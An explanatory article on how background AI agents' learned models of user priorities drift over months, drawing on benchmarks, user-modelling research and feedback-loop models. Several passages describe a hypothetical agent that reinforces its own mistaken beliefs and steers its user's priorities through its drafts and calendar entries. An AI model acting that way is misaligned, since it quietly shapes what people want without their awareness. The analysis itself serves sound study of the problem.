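# Drift in AI agents' learned models of user priorities during months of background operation

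## What does a background agent learn about its user, and how can that go wrong?

A background agent is an AI agent (a language model that can use software tools to carry out tasks) that runs for weeks or months, wakes on events or timers, and acts without a fresh request each time. It might sort a person's email, draft their documents or watch for a price to drop. To do this well, it needs some idea of what the person wants. Much of the appeal is that users give few instructions, so the agent has to infer a good deal from their behaviour, such as which messages they open and which drafts they accept, edit or ignore. Researchers call this evidence implicit feedback.

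An agent's user model is its stored beliefs about what its user wants. These may be text notes, numbers or the weights of the language model itself. The agent decides what to do next mostly from its beliefs about the user's priorities. A priority is how much one goal or task matters to the user relative to others competing for the same time or resources. A task can therefore drop in priority when something more urgent turns up, even if the user cares about it as much as before.

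Drift is a growing gap between the user model and the user's actual priorities. Mara, for example, runs a department and has a background agent that sorts her queue and drafts documents. In January a grant application takes most of her time, and the agent learns to put anything about the grant first. In April hiring matters more, but Mara never tells the agent. It keeps working, and to her it looks as competent as it did in January.

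### The agents of late 2026

Developers often call these products always-on agents, a name that fits the user's experience better than the machinery. *Building always-on agents* (2026), a developer guide that the AI company Anthropic published in November, describes an agent that is asleep most of the time. When an event arrives, such as a scheduled task or a signal from another program, the agent wakes, opens a session (a transcript of messages and tool calls), does the work, saves information about what happened, and goes back to sleep. This cycle repeats indefinitely. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a run.

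Five components surround this cycle: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. The inbox is a durable list, usually a database table, where every source sends its events and a worker program picks them up. Without it, two events that arrive together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. Memory is the component most relevant to drift. When a job candidate emails Mara, the run that handles the email starts with whatever earlier runs saved about Mara, such as a note that the grant comes first.

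OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026, three weeks after Meta released a rival personal agent, Muse, in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "built to handle everything". Each dot runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, works from its own cloud computer and can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins, as Riley reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026). When its owner has given it nothing to do, a dot looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

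OpenAI presents learning about the user as a central feature. The Japanese edition of its announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says that a dot picks up its user's preferences, way of thinking and expected quality of work as the two work together. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced on 2 December that Plus subscribers worldwide would get dots, promises that they "learn what matters to you" and can take on ongoing responsibilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared delegating to a dot with delegating to an engineer or a chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The chief of staff comparison is apt, since a chief of staff spends much of the day judging what deserves the boss's attention. In early December 2026 the oldest publicly available dots were less than ten weeks old, so hardly anyone has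 yet seen how one responds to a change like Mara's.

### How one system turns screenshots into beliefs

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, called a General User Model (GUM), that learns about a person by watching their computer. It stores what it learns as propositions, which are plain sentences about the user, each with a confidence score. After the paper's first author added his exercise logs to the usual data, the system produced a proposition about a priority in the sense above: he was putting a paper deadline ahead of routine exercise. It gave this a confidence of 0.6.

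When the user types or clicks, the system captures the screen, and a model that can read images writes a transcript of what appeared and what the user did. An audit step then tries to discard anything the user would not expect the system to record, such as banking credentials. Next, a language model writes out its reasoning about what remains and uses it to form a proposition about the user. It rates its confidence in the proposition from 1 to 10, and the system rescales that rating to between 0 and 1. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, "the user is invited to a friend's wedding" gets a confidence of 1.0, while "the user needs to buy or rent a suit" is a guess and gets 0.4.

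Each proposition also receives a decay score, which is meant to capture how quickly it will go out of date. The language model picks the score case by case, since "the user is eating ice cream" expires sooner than "the user is a PhD student". The score comes into play at the retrieval step, when the system searches its store for older propositions related to a new one. A word-matching search gives each old proposition a relevance score, and the system multiplies that score by

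γ = exp(−α · k · age)

where α is the decay score, k is set at 2 and age is in days. It then favours a varied selection over near-duplicates, and a language model labels each result as identical to the new proposition, similar or unrelated.

Shaikh and colleagues explain the decay score in two contradictory ways. Early in the paper, they give "is a PhD student" a score of 1.0 and say that it decays slowly, while a passing bout of debugging gets 0.6. But under the formula, a higher score means faster decay, so the PhD entry would keep about 14% of its relevance after one day and the debugging entry about 30%, the reverse of what the example intends. In a later example, which agrees with the formula, two scattered observations about ice cream recipes, with scores of 4 and 2, merge into a regular habit with a score of 1.

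The formula also sharply lowers the relevance of old beliefs over the weeks and months that a background agent runs. If the lowest score, 1 out of 10, becomes 0.1 after rescaling, even the most durable belief keeps about a quarter of its relevance after a week and about a quarter of one percent after thirty days. A January belief about Mara's grant would rarely surface in April if it competed with anything newer, unless later observations had produced it again. However, decay affects only this ranking, and programs that query the GUM can switch it off. A proposition's confidence stays the same until the last step, revision, changes it.

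During revision, the language model reads the old and new propositions with the evidence for each, rewrites them, and assigns new confidence and decay scores. Agreement tends to raise confidence, as in the ice cream example, where two propositions with confidence 6 became one with confidence 10. Contradiction can lower it, even to zero. A proposition with zero confidence stays in the store but no longer appears in ordinary searches.

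In the first of two studies, 18 people each gave the system their last 200 emails in order, then judged a sample of its propositions as right or wrong. They marked 76% of the full system's propositions correct. Stripped-down versions scored about as well (73% and 74%), though participants preferred the full system's propositions in side-by-side comparisons. In the second study, five people let the system watch their screens for five days and marked 79% of the sampled propositions correct.

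An agent that decides what to act on also needs reliable confidence scores. Shaikh and colleagues tested them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the proposition was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and answering "50%" every time scores 0.25. The system scored 0.17 in the email study, against 0.36 for a version without retrieval, and 0.28 in the screen study. The team describes both results as calibrated, but a forecaster who gave every proposition in the email study the same 76% would have scored about 0.18, almost level with the system. In the screen study, a flat 79% would have scored about 0.17, and even a flat 50% would have beaten the system.

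Most of the error, however, came from confidence that was too low, which is the safer direction for an assistant, and the email propositions with the maximum confidence were all correct. The order of the scores may therefore be useful even where the numbers are off. But some of the propositions participants judged were plain facts, such as a person's employer or research field, which people accepted with little hesitation. Others were about priorities, such as one person's putting messages from an advisor first. An average over both kinds doesn't show how well the system does on priorities alone. Five days is also too short for a belief to go out of date the way it does for Mara's agent.

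Participants said that some models gave too much weight to one part of their lives, such as a hobby or a recent purchase. One model drew a fairly confident conclusion about its user's interests from a phishing email. Several people said that the system missed whatever they did away from the computer, or that their inbox didn't represent their life well. Mara's agent would similarly miss her hiring work if she does it in corridors and on the phone.

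### Three different failures

The simplest way Mara's agent can go wrong is by holding a stale belief, one about the user that was once right and no longer is. The grant did come first in January. In April there was a priority change, meaning a real change in what the user wants, whatever caused it, but the agent's belief stayed the same. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory system, gives an everyday example. A user mentions being in Singapore and asks for a dinner recommendation. After the trip, the user asks for takeaway near home, and the assistant suggests restaurants in Singapore. OpenAI's newer system revises such memories as time passes. Travel is a fairly easy case, though, because a trip has an end date, while no calendar entry marks when hiring became more important to Mara than the grant.

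Ordinary evidence can at least expose stale beliefs. If Mara spends April reading applications on her computer, her recorded behaviour contradicts the user model, and an attentive agent could notice.

A self-reinforcing belief is harder to catch, because it leads the agent to act in ways that produce more evidence for it. Suppose the agent still believes in April that the grant comes first. It puts messages about the grant at the top of the queue and attaches finished drafts to them. Mara opens the messages at the top and approves the drafts because they are good and take a minute to read. The agent records prompt attention and a high acceptance rate for grant work. Hiring messages sit further down without drafts, and she gets to them late or deals with them elsewhere. The agent's evidence now suggests that the grant matters more than before, though Mara would say it matters less. A belief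 that was false from the start can also grow this way, as the one from the phishing email could have if an assistant had begun to act on it.

The third failure is induced change, a change in the user's priorities that the agent's own behaviour caused. Suppose the agent's user model still wrongly ranks grants first, so the agent keeps finding new funding calls and preparing strong applications for them. Mara would have stopped after one, but with so much of the work already done, she submits a second and a third. By June she sees raising money as the main part of her job. The user model is now correct, so there is no drift left to measure, and if the agent asked Mara about her priorities, her honest answer would confirm the model. Describing what happened requires the notion of her unaided priorities, which are those she would show if the agent had not acted on or influenced the matter. It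 is harder to say whether the change was bad for her, because colleagues and assistants regularly influence people's priorities, often to their benefit.

In practice the failures overlap, and the screen study shows how hard they can be to tell apart. Shaikh and colleagues built an assistant called Gumbo on their user model. It offered suggestions, and carried some of them out, whenever it estimated that the benefit outweighed the interruption. One participant had long had a podcast at the top of a to-do list because an advisor kept recommending it. Gumbo looked into the podcast and produced an outline linking it to the participant's research, but the participant found those links worthless. The suggestion still prompted the participant to finally listen to the podcast and then spend hours on the material. Another participant watched game streamers whom Gumbo had recommended.

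Gumbo was capturing these people's screens throughout, so its suggestions could affect what it recorded next. Hours of work on the podcast might mean that the participant had always wanted to get to it and needed a push, that the push had raised its priority, or that the podcast had briefly displaced something more important. The screenshots would look the same in each case. The system stores a source, a time and an identifier with each observation, but none of these shows whether Gumbo had prompted the behaviour.

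### Why little supervision makes the failures last

Chatbot users make a small correction with each request. If Mara types "help me write this job advert", the assistant learns what matters to her at that moment, whatever its stored notes contain. A background agent mostly works without such requests. If Mara's agent runs twenty times a day, a belief that went out of date on 1 April will have been available in about 600 runs by the end of the month, and she may never have corrected it.

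When a belief is self-reinforcing, the delay also makes it harder to correct, because every run can add evidence for the mistaken belief. An agent that finally receives one contrary signal in May has to weigh it against weeks of apparent agreement. Meanwhile, a change the agent has induced in the user can become permanent. By the time Mara stops to reconsider during her third application, she may have turned down other work, and undoing the change would bring losses of its own.

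The safeguards on current products sensibly protect against a different danger, such as a dot sending the wrong email. Riley reported that a dot's actions must pass an automatic review if they could touch the user's accounts or share information, and that its connections to the user's apps are read-only during proactive research. But sorting hiring messages below grant messages doesn't harm an account or leak information. A read-only agent also still chooses what to look into and what to bring to its owner's attention, and those choices are enough to start the loop described above. Approvals can strengthen the loop too, because when Mara agrees that the agent may send a grant draft, the agent may also record that the grant matters to her.

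Users have some ways to check and correct what an agent does and learns. Dots send their owners progress updates and questions. *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026), an account of the first days with one, describes a list of recent activity and permission requests that arrived naturally as tasks needed them. Anthropic cites better judgment about when to check in with the user as one reason for the revival of always-on agents. Gumbo had a page where people could read, edit and delete its propositions, and ChatGPT has a summary of its memories that users can correct. But these tools help only when users open them, and attention fades quickly. During the five-day screen study, two of the five participants sometimes forgot that Gumbo was watching.

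## How often do priorities change, and do current AI systems notice?

Drift is a serious problem only if people change what they want while an agent is running. Researchers have rarely measured such changes over weeks or months, and psychologists have mostly followed broad personality traits over years. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) came closer to a background agent's timescale in *HorizonBench*. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks so that the simulated users in their test of AI systems would change about as often as real people do.

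### How much people changed in 13 weeks

In each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were concrete, such as a taste for spicy food or crowded places, and others concerned values, such as planning ahead or seeking recognition. Participants also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, picked six of their preferences it might affect, and rated those. In the next survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated the same six again.

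Li and colleagues counted an event as changing a person's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, the distance from neutral to either end of the scale. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this standard (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The share depends heavily on the threshold, and is 69.6% at one point, 45.7% at two and 6.6% at four. The team chose three points to capture large changes, but nothing in the data shows that a preference becomes a different one at that threshold.

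People also give slightly different answers to the same question on different days, even when nothing has happened to them. Estimating how much of the 17.5% is such noise would require the same figure for people whose planned event did not take place. The survey recorded some events that fell through or were postponed, but Li and colleagues left these cases out of the estimate and report no separate rate for them. The 17.5% therefore measures how often ratings changed a lot after an event, whether or not the event caused the change. The participants were also unusual in that nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

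A rough calculation shows what the figure could mean for an agent that runs for six months. Suppose its user goes through one such event every two weeks, and each has an independent 17.5% chance of changing the user's preferences. The chance of no change in 26 weeks is then

0.825¹³ ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. The ends of the confidence interval give 4% and 16%, and the four-point threshold gives 41%.

This overstates how often an arbitrary preference changes. Participants picked the six preferences because they expected the event to affect them, and most of what an agent believes about its user has no such connection to the current fortnight's news. Even among the six, only 2.6 ratings moved on average in the events that counted. Each of the six therefore moved in roughly 8% of all events, and a preference exposed to all 13 events would have about a 36% chance of never moving.

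The 8% also depends on the assumption of independence. If half of all people never changed and the other half changed after 35% of events, the average would still be 17.5%, but about half would finish the six months unchanged. Some changes will also reverse, so a preference that moved in March may be back where it started by June. The 8% is best read as the chance that nothing on a person's list of likely changes moved much. An agent with hundreds of beliefs about its user should expect some of them to go stale in six months, but it can't use the figure to guess which.

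Priorities may change more often than these ratings do, because participants rated each preference separately and didn't rank them against each other. Mara could have given both the grant and hiring a seven in January and again in April, even though she had reversed the order in which she wanted them done.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides a second estimate, from behavioural records. It analysed more than a million social media interactions over 30 days and traced 1,554 sustained interests. People kept returning to 77% of them, while 13% faded, 8% were new and growing, and 1% were short bursts. So about a fifth of interests rose or fell within a month. However, to protect privacy, the dataset pools the histories of about ten similar users and draws artificial users from each pool, so an interest may seem to fade partly because of whose clicks were sampled. The platform's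 recommendations also determined what people saw, so some of the 77% may have lasted because the feed kept showing related posts.

### How well people foresee their own changes

Psychological research suggests that people tend to underestimate how much their priorities will change, though critics dispute how strong this tendency is. Users may therefore not think to warn an agent about a coming change or put an end date on their instructions.

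In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some participants how much they had changed over the past ten years and others how much they would change over the next ten. They compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both concern the same decade of life. In the study of preferences, 7,130 people answered questions about their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday. At every age, people predicted fewer changes than those ten years older remembered. The same pattern appeared for personality and core values. The researchers called this the end of history illusion because people seemed to treat the present as the point when they had finished changing.

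Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study by Quoidbach and colleagues relied on people's memories of their former selves instead of measuring actual change. The team had made one check on this, using a separate group of 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. Agreement between the two results was 0.52, where a higher number means less change. In the team's own sample, present personality had an agreement of 0.51 with remembered personality and 0.65 with predicted personality. On average, then, people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. However, the check compared different people who took different tests, and it covered only personality.

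Later work compared predictions and outcomes for the same individuals, using a long-running American survey that asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10, and how satisfied they expected to be in ten years. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, found that people's satisfaction changed more than they had predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, replied that only 36% of people had expected too little change, while 38% were about right and 26% had expected too much. These findings can both be true. When Busseri and Harris repeated the first analysis, they also found that people underestimated change slightly on average, predicting 0.82 points when the actual change was 0.97, even though most individuals did not underestimate it.

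A statistical problem further weakens the original finding. People who think they are as likely to move up a scale as down may reasonably predict no movement, even though they will almost always move. One of the 2013 follow-up studies avoided this problem by asking people how much they would change "as a person", and it found the same pattern. Expecting stability can also be reasonable. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality*, young adults thought they had become more open and extraverted but expected no further change, which broadly matches how those traits develop with age. The tendency also varies between cultures, according to *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*.

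Economists have a related idea called projection bias. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2003 that people overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their current ones. A familiar example is shopping for the week while hungry. Projection bias may matter more for background agents than the end of history illusion does, because it can operate over days or weeks. Participants in the 13-week study predicted their own ratings for each later survey. Li and colleagues point out that these forecasts allow a direct test of projection bias, but they don't report how accurate the forecasts were. So when Mara tells her agent in January that the grant comes first, it is an open question whether she can predict, even roughly, how long that will remain true.

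### Remembering a statement and updating a belief

An assistant can remember everything its user has said and still be wrong about what the user wants now. It also has to work out when an earlier statement no longer applies, often without being told. Many older tests of AI memory don't measure this ability separately from recall, because they either keep the user's preferences fixed or have the user announce the change.

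Li and colleagues designed HorizonBench to separate the two. Real conversations don't record when or why someone's preference changed, so the team's software first sets what a simulated user wants and when a life event changes it. A language model then writes six months of conversations to match. The user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preference then, although later conversations may reveal it.

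In one example, a restaurant owner who has just been through a breakup prefers to be comforted with stories and images. That autumn her restaurant burns down, the community rebuilds it, and she wins a national heritage award. By then the software has changed her preference to step-by-step plans. In December, nervous about a radio debate, she asks the assistant for a "confidence jolt". The model under test reads the history and picks one of five replies. The correct reply offers three steps, while another tells a story, which would have been correct in September.

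The benchmark has 4,245 such questions about 360 simulated users, and the preference has changed in 59% of the questions. Of the 25 models in the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 did best with 52.8%. Ten models scored below 20%, the score expected from random guessing.

Scores below chance are a sign that the questions are unusual. Before including a question, Li and colleagues gave it to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five got it wrong. Only 9.4% of candidate questions survived. The filter usefully removes questions that a model could answer from the options alone, but it also leaves mostly cases where the natural-looking reply is wrong. A model that falls back on what most people would want therefore does worse than random guessing among the five options. With a looser filter that required only three of the five models to fail, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%.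 The 52.8% is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't estimate how often an assistant misjudges a real user.

Most of the difficulty was there even when preferences had not changed, so the test does not mainly measure failure to notice change. On average the models answered 25.1% of questions correctly when the preference had changed and 27.9% when it had not, a gap of 2.7 points before rounding. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences, so the gap is probably real. The filter doesn't seem to explain why the gap is so small, because the gap was 2.5 points with the looser filter. The gap widened to 5.7 points in a version with shorter histories, where the relevant statement should have been easier to find.

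When models answer wrongly, they seem to favour the user's old preferences, but how strongly depends a great deal on how the questions were made. A model that chose at random among the four wrong options would pick the outdated one 25% of the time. The models picked it in 29.2% of their errors on average, and every one of them exceeded 25%. Three different language models wrote the questions, and most of the excess comes from those by OpenAI's o3, where the outdated option accounted for 38.2% of errors. On the other two sets, which make up more than three quarters of the benchmark, the figures were 25.7% and 24.6%, close to chance. The share was much higher in some variants, reaching 54.3% of errors with the looser filter.

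A smaller experiment gives better evidence that updating is a separate problem from remembering. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the life event, and any that later expressed the new preference. They tested two newer models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, which runs OpenAI's dots. Shortening the history didn't help, as the table shows, which suggests that the models' trouble wasn't in finding the right passages.

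| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Adding one sentence in which the user states the new preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6 Astra kept most of its gain when that sentence was replaced with a paraphrase that never named the new preference, a check that the models weren't just matching words. The result for Gemini 4 Argon is less clear, because the paraphrase added 6.7 points and an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an inbox added 4.6. Even when the user stated the change, GPT-6 Astra got half the questions wrong, so inferring the change can't have been its only difficulty.

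Some of these errors may reflect flaws in the test rather than in the models. Whether an award should make someone prefer step-by-step plans is debatable, and the answer counted as correct came from the language model that wrote the story. Li and colleagues checked this by showing human annotators 60 questions, along with the old preference and what the user had said about the event. The majority of three annotators chose the intended new preference 86.7% of the time, and all three chose it 70% of the time. This suggests that most of the changes can be inferred, though the annotators had an easier task than the models because they knew which preference was in question and read only the relevant conversation. On the 42 questions that all three annotators got right, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 76.2% when given the full history, so current systems differ widely in this ability.

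Many assistants retrieve a few passages that resemble the current question instead of reading everything a user has ever said, much as the General User Model searches its stored propositions. When the team gave Claude Opus 4.5 the ten best-matching turns instead of the full history, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 42%, depending on the search method. Word matching found the conversation that mentioned the life event in 18.5% of cases, slightly less often than a random draw would have, because a message about a fire has few words in common with a request for encouragement. For the same reason, a search for "what should go at the top of Mara's queue" may miss the email in which two of her staff resigned.

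### Knowing about a change and acting on it

An agent that has recognised a change must also let it affect what it does. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested these abilities separately, using 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier belief without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The researchers then ask three kinds of question:

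- whether the user still cycles to work, which tests whether the model recognises that the belief is out of date
- for a bicycle maintenance plan, "since the user rides a bike every day", which tests whether it resists a false premise
- for a commuting plan for the week, which tests whether it applies the change without a prompt

The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall, but its results varied widely across the three measures. When the old and new remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, it recognised the outdated belief 92% of the time and applied the change 71% of the time, but resisted the false premise only 30% of the time. When a change in one fact affected another, as the broken leg affected the commute, recognition fell to 69%, application to 55% and resistance to 14%.

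The low scores on false premises are partly defensible. People who say they ride every day usually do, and an assistant that kept disputing such remarks would be tiresome. But a background agent often gets its premises from its own notes. If each run of Mara's agent starts with a note that the grant comes first, the agent faces something close to the second kind of question each time, and Mara hasn't vouched for the premise.

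Chao and colleagues also looked inside LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested. When new evidence came in, the system's search found the outdated entry among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. The old and new beliefs then sat side by side in memory. For questions with a false premise, the search brought up the new evidence 77.5% of the time, and LightMem still failed 99% of those cases. (How a system might settle such conflicts when it stores the evidence is a matter for the later discussion of updating without asking.)

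Every scenario in STALE contains a real change, so a model that treated every old belief as outdated could score well. HorizonBench avoids this limitation. Some of the inferences STALE expects are also weak. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the model is expected to conclude that the user has moved away, though they might only be on holiday.

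PersonaMem-v3, by Jiang and colleagues, reports higher scores on questions asked after a preference had changed or a short-term interest had expired. GPT-5.5 scored about 80% when it worked from a written summary of the user that it maintained itself, and it relied on the outdated interest in about 26% of cases. With a commercial memory product that retrieved individual facts, the same model scored 57% and relied on the outdated interest in 51% of cases. The test mostly covers interests with a natural end, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car. These are closer to the Singapore trip in OpenAI's example than to Mara's shift from the grant to hiring, so the higher scores offer little reassurance that current systems would notice a shift like hers.

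*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to a background agent's job. Agents use software tools to order deliveries, choose restaurants and book travel for 56 simulated users. The users have more than 2,000 preferences between them, some of which appear, disappear or shift between tasks. Evidence of these preferences includes conversations and records of browsing, orders and searches. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 50% of tasks on average, but it succeeded in all four attempts on only 34% of them.

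Chen and colleagues then gave the agents the users' true preferences, so the agents did not need to infer or update anything. The Claude models' average rose only from 46% to 51%, and the DeepSeek models' from 44% to 53%. Much of the failure therefore comes from misapplying preferences, for instance by picking the most popular restaurant instead of the one that suits the user, and a perfect user model would not fix it. The main results include no separate score for preferences that had changed, so VitaBench provides little evidence of how well agents notice change.

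### What simulated users and chat histories leave out

All four tests are more informative about assistants that talk with people than about agents that watch them work. In HorizonBench and STALE, the user always mentions the event that matters, but Mara may never mention hers. Her agent would have to notice that she has been opening applications, moving meetings and answering grant emails more briefly. Such evidence is far more plentiful than conversation, which could make the task easier, but it is also more ambiguous. A week of short replies may mean that the grant matters less, or that Mara has a cold. PersonaMem-v3 and VitaBench include behavioural records, but these cover scrolling and shopping, which usually show more about a person's taste than about which of two duties comes first.

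The preferences in HorizonBench also have little to do with office work. Its mix of conversations is based on data about how people use AI companions and chatbots. About a quarter are for emotional support, a quarter for writing stories together and a fifth for romance. Many of the questions are about the style of a reply, such as its tone or structure. Giving one user the right tone doesn't stop an assistant from doing the same for others, but an agent that moves one task to the top of a queue has to move another down.

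Agents can also infer a change in priorities where there is none. Mara might spend two days on a budget crisis without wanting her agent to reorganise her spring around budgets. *PairPref* (2026) tests 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user's preference stays the same but should affect the reply differently. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), roughly 10% of the simulated users never change, which helps identify systems that update too readily. Over months of work, an agent would encounter many more unusual days than real changes, so false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones.

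The largest omission is the agent's own influence. In HorizonBench and STALE, the history is complete before the model reads it, so the model's answers can't affect what the user does next. These benchmarks therefore can't test how a system handles self-reinforcing beliefs or induced changes. *CAPTURE* (2026) tests whether assistants can distinguish real changes, including gradual and recurring ones, from planted false memories. It counts only what comes from the user as evidence of a preference. That rule would stop Mara's agent from treating its own grant drafts as proof that she cares about grants, but her approval of those drafts would still count, so the belief could continue to reinforce itself.

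## How do an agent's own actions distort what it learns?

A background agent that learns from its user's behaviour also learns indirectly from its own decisions, because those decisions affect what the user sees, does and comes to want. As a result, its model of the user's priorities can be wrong even when every entry in its records is accurate.

### Three sources of distortion

An agent sees reactions only to what it offers. The belief about Mara's grant reinforced itself because she could accept only the drafts she was given, and none were about hiring. This also makes it easier for an agent to discover that it overrates a priority than that it underrates one. If the agent overrates grants, it keeps offering grant drafts, which Mara can start rejecting. But if it underrates hiring, the rating stays low because she gets no hiring drafts to accept.

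An agent can also count its own choices as the user's. Mara's agent might reserve Tuesday mornings in her calendar for grant writing. She leaves the entries alone because moving them is a nuisance. A month later the agent reads the calendar, finds four mornings set aside for grants, and concludes that grants matter a great deal to her. It makes the same mistake if it treats documents it wrote itself as evidence of her interests. A default that the user accepts is some evidence of her priorities, since Mara would probably have deleted an entry that got in her way, but much weaker evidence than a morning she reserved herself.

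Finally, repeated exposure can change what the user wants. People often discover what they value by trying things, and *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models how the choice of what they try affects what they learn. When experiences usually occur together, people struggle to tell which one they enjoyed. A pleasant surprise from something they had underrated can then raise their opinion of something they already overrated. For example, Mara's grant work always arrives with a finished draft, so she may conclude that she enjoys raising money when she actually enjoys having the writing done for her.

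### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn, a model from the 1920s, shows what happens when an agent counts its own choices as evidence. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

The first ball is red half the time. If it is, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of a second red is 2/3. The probability of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blacks have the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) notes that after any number of draws, every possible share of red is equally likely. After 100 draws, an urn with a single red ball is as likely as an evenly balanced one.

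The share of red balls also settles down, because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills. The central theorem, given in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007), is that the share always approaches some limit, and that this limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One urn might settle at 83% red and another at 12%. Although nothing favours either colour, there is a 20% chance that one of them ends up with more than nine tenths of the balls.

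Red now stands for the grant and black for hiring. Whenever Mara's agent has spare time, it picks one of the two tasks, each with a probability equal to its share of the log. It then does the task and logs it as evidence of what matters to her. Its estimate of her priorities becomes stable even though those priorities play no part in the process. Real evidence at the start helps only partly. If the log begins with ten real observations of each task, the 95% range for each task's long-run share still runs from about 29% to 71%.

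Someone who had only the log could not tell whether the agent had been recording its own choices or those of a user who really does choose grants 83% of the time. Pemantle shows that the order of the draws carries no information, and that an urn heading for 83% red produces the same statistics as independent draws with an 83% chance of red. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing where each log entry came from.

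Many agents favour the leading task more strongly than the urn does. Sorting a queue is an extreme case, since the top-ranked task goes first every time. Pemantle discusses a milder version in which someone draws three balls and adds one of the majority colour. If 60% of the balls are red, red wins about 65% of the time, and its share eventually goes to 0 or 1. If the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls, or to any power above one, every draw after some point is the same colour. Economists have used this version to explain how an inferior technology can take over a market through early luck. The log of Mara's agent is already large by April, and Oliveira (2018) proved in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that a colour with more than half the balls in a large urn will very probably keep its lead.

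Evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's choices can undo this, though perhaps too slowly. In a variant by Bernard Friedman, each draw adds balls of both colours, but more of the colour drawn. The share of red then always returns to one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other. The catch is the speed. With nine balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the average distance from one half shrinks in proportion to

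n^(−0.2)

where n is the number of draws. Halving it takes 32 times as many draws, so an agent whose log was lopsided after one month would still have half the imbalance after more than two and a half years.

### Predictive policing and a correction

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to choose where to send patrols. Officers discover crime only where they go, so the software's earlier output affects its later data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime, and its colour shows which of two neighbourhoods the crime was in. The ball drawn each day determines where a single officer goes, and another ball of that colour is added only if the officer finds a crime.

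If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, this is a slower Pólya urn, and the final split of patrols depends on the initial records and luck. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, a proportional split of patrols would be about 48% to 52%, but in the long run the urn sends the officer to the second neighbourhood every time.

Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. In one comparison, the busier neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days. Each record had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, but this modest forgetting was not enough to prevent the shift. Including crimes reported by residents helped much more, because those reports don't depend on where patrols go. When reports and discoveries had equal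 weight, the busier neighbourhood's share under the team's formula is about 60%, close to the correct figure. That assumes residents report crime at its true rate, which the team considers generous.

The urn model ranks the neighbourhood with more crime first and only exaggerates the difference. The right order might be enough for an agent deciding what to put at the top of a queue, but if the order changes, the log can be very slow to reflect it. Suppose that Mara has reacted approvingly to work on grants 11% of the time and to work on hiring 10% of the time, and that the log holds 100 grant entries for every hiring entry. If the two rates then swap, the number of grant entries would have to grow by a factor of about 10²⁰ before hiring caught up. Even if hiring were now twice as likely as grants to get approval, grant entries would first have to grow a hundredfold.

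Ensign and colleagues' correction is to throw away some of the records. If patrols go to neighbourhood A 90% of the time, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there, and 10% of those they discover in B. Let p be the chance of visiting a neighbourhood and λ the chance of finding crime on a visit. The chance of adding a ball is then

- for A: p(A) × λ(A) × p(B)
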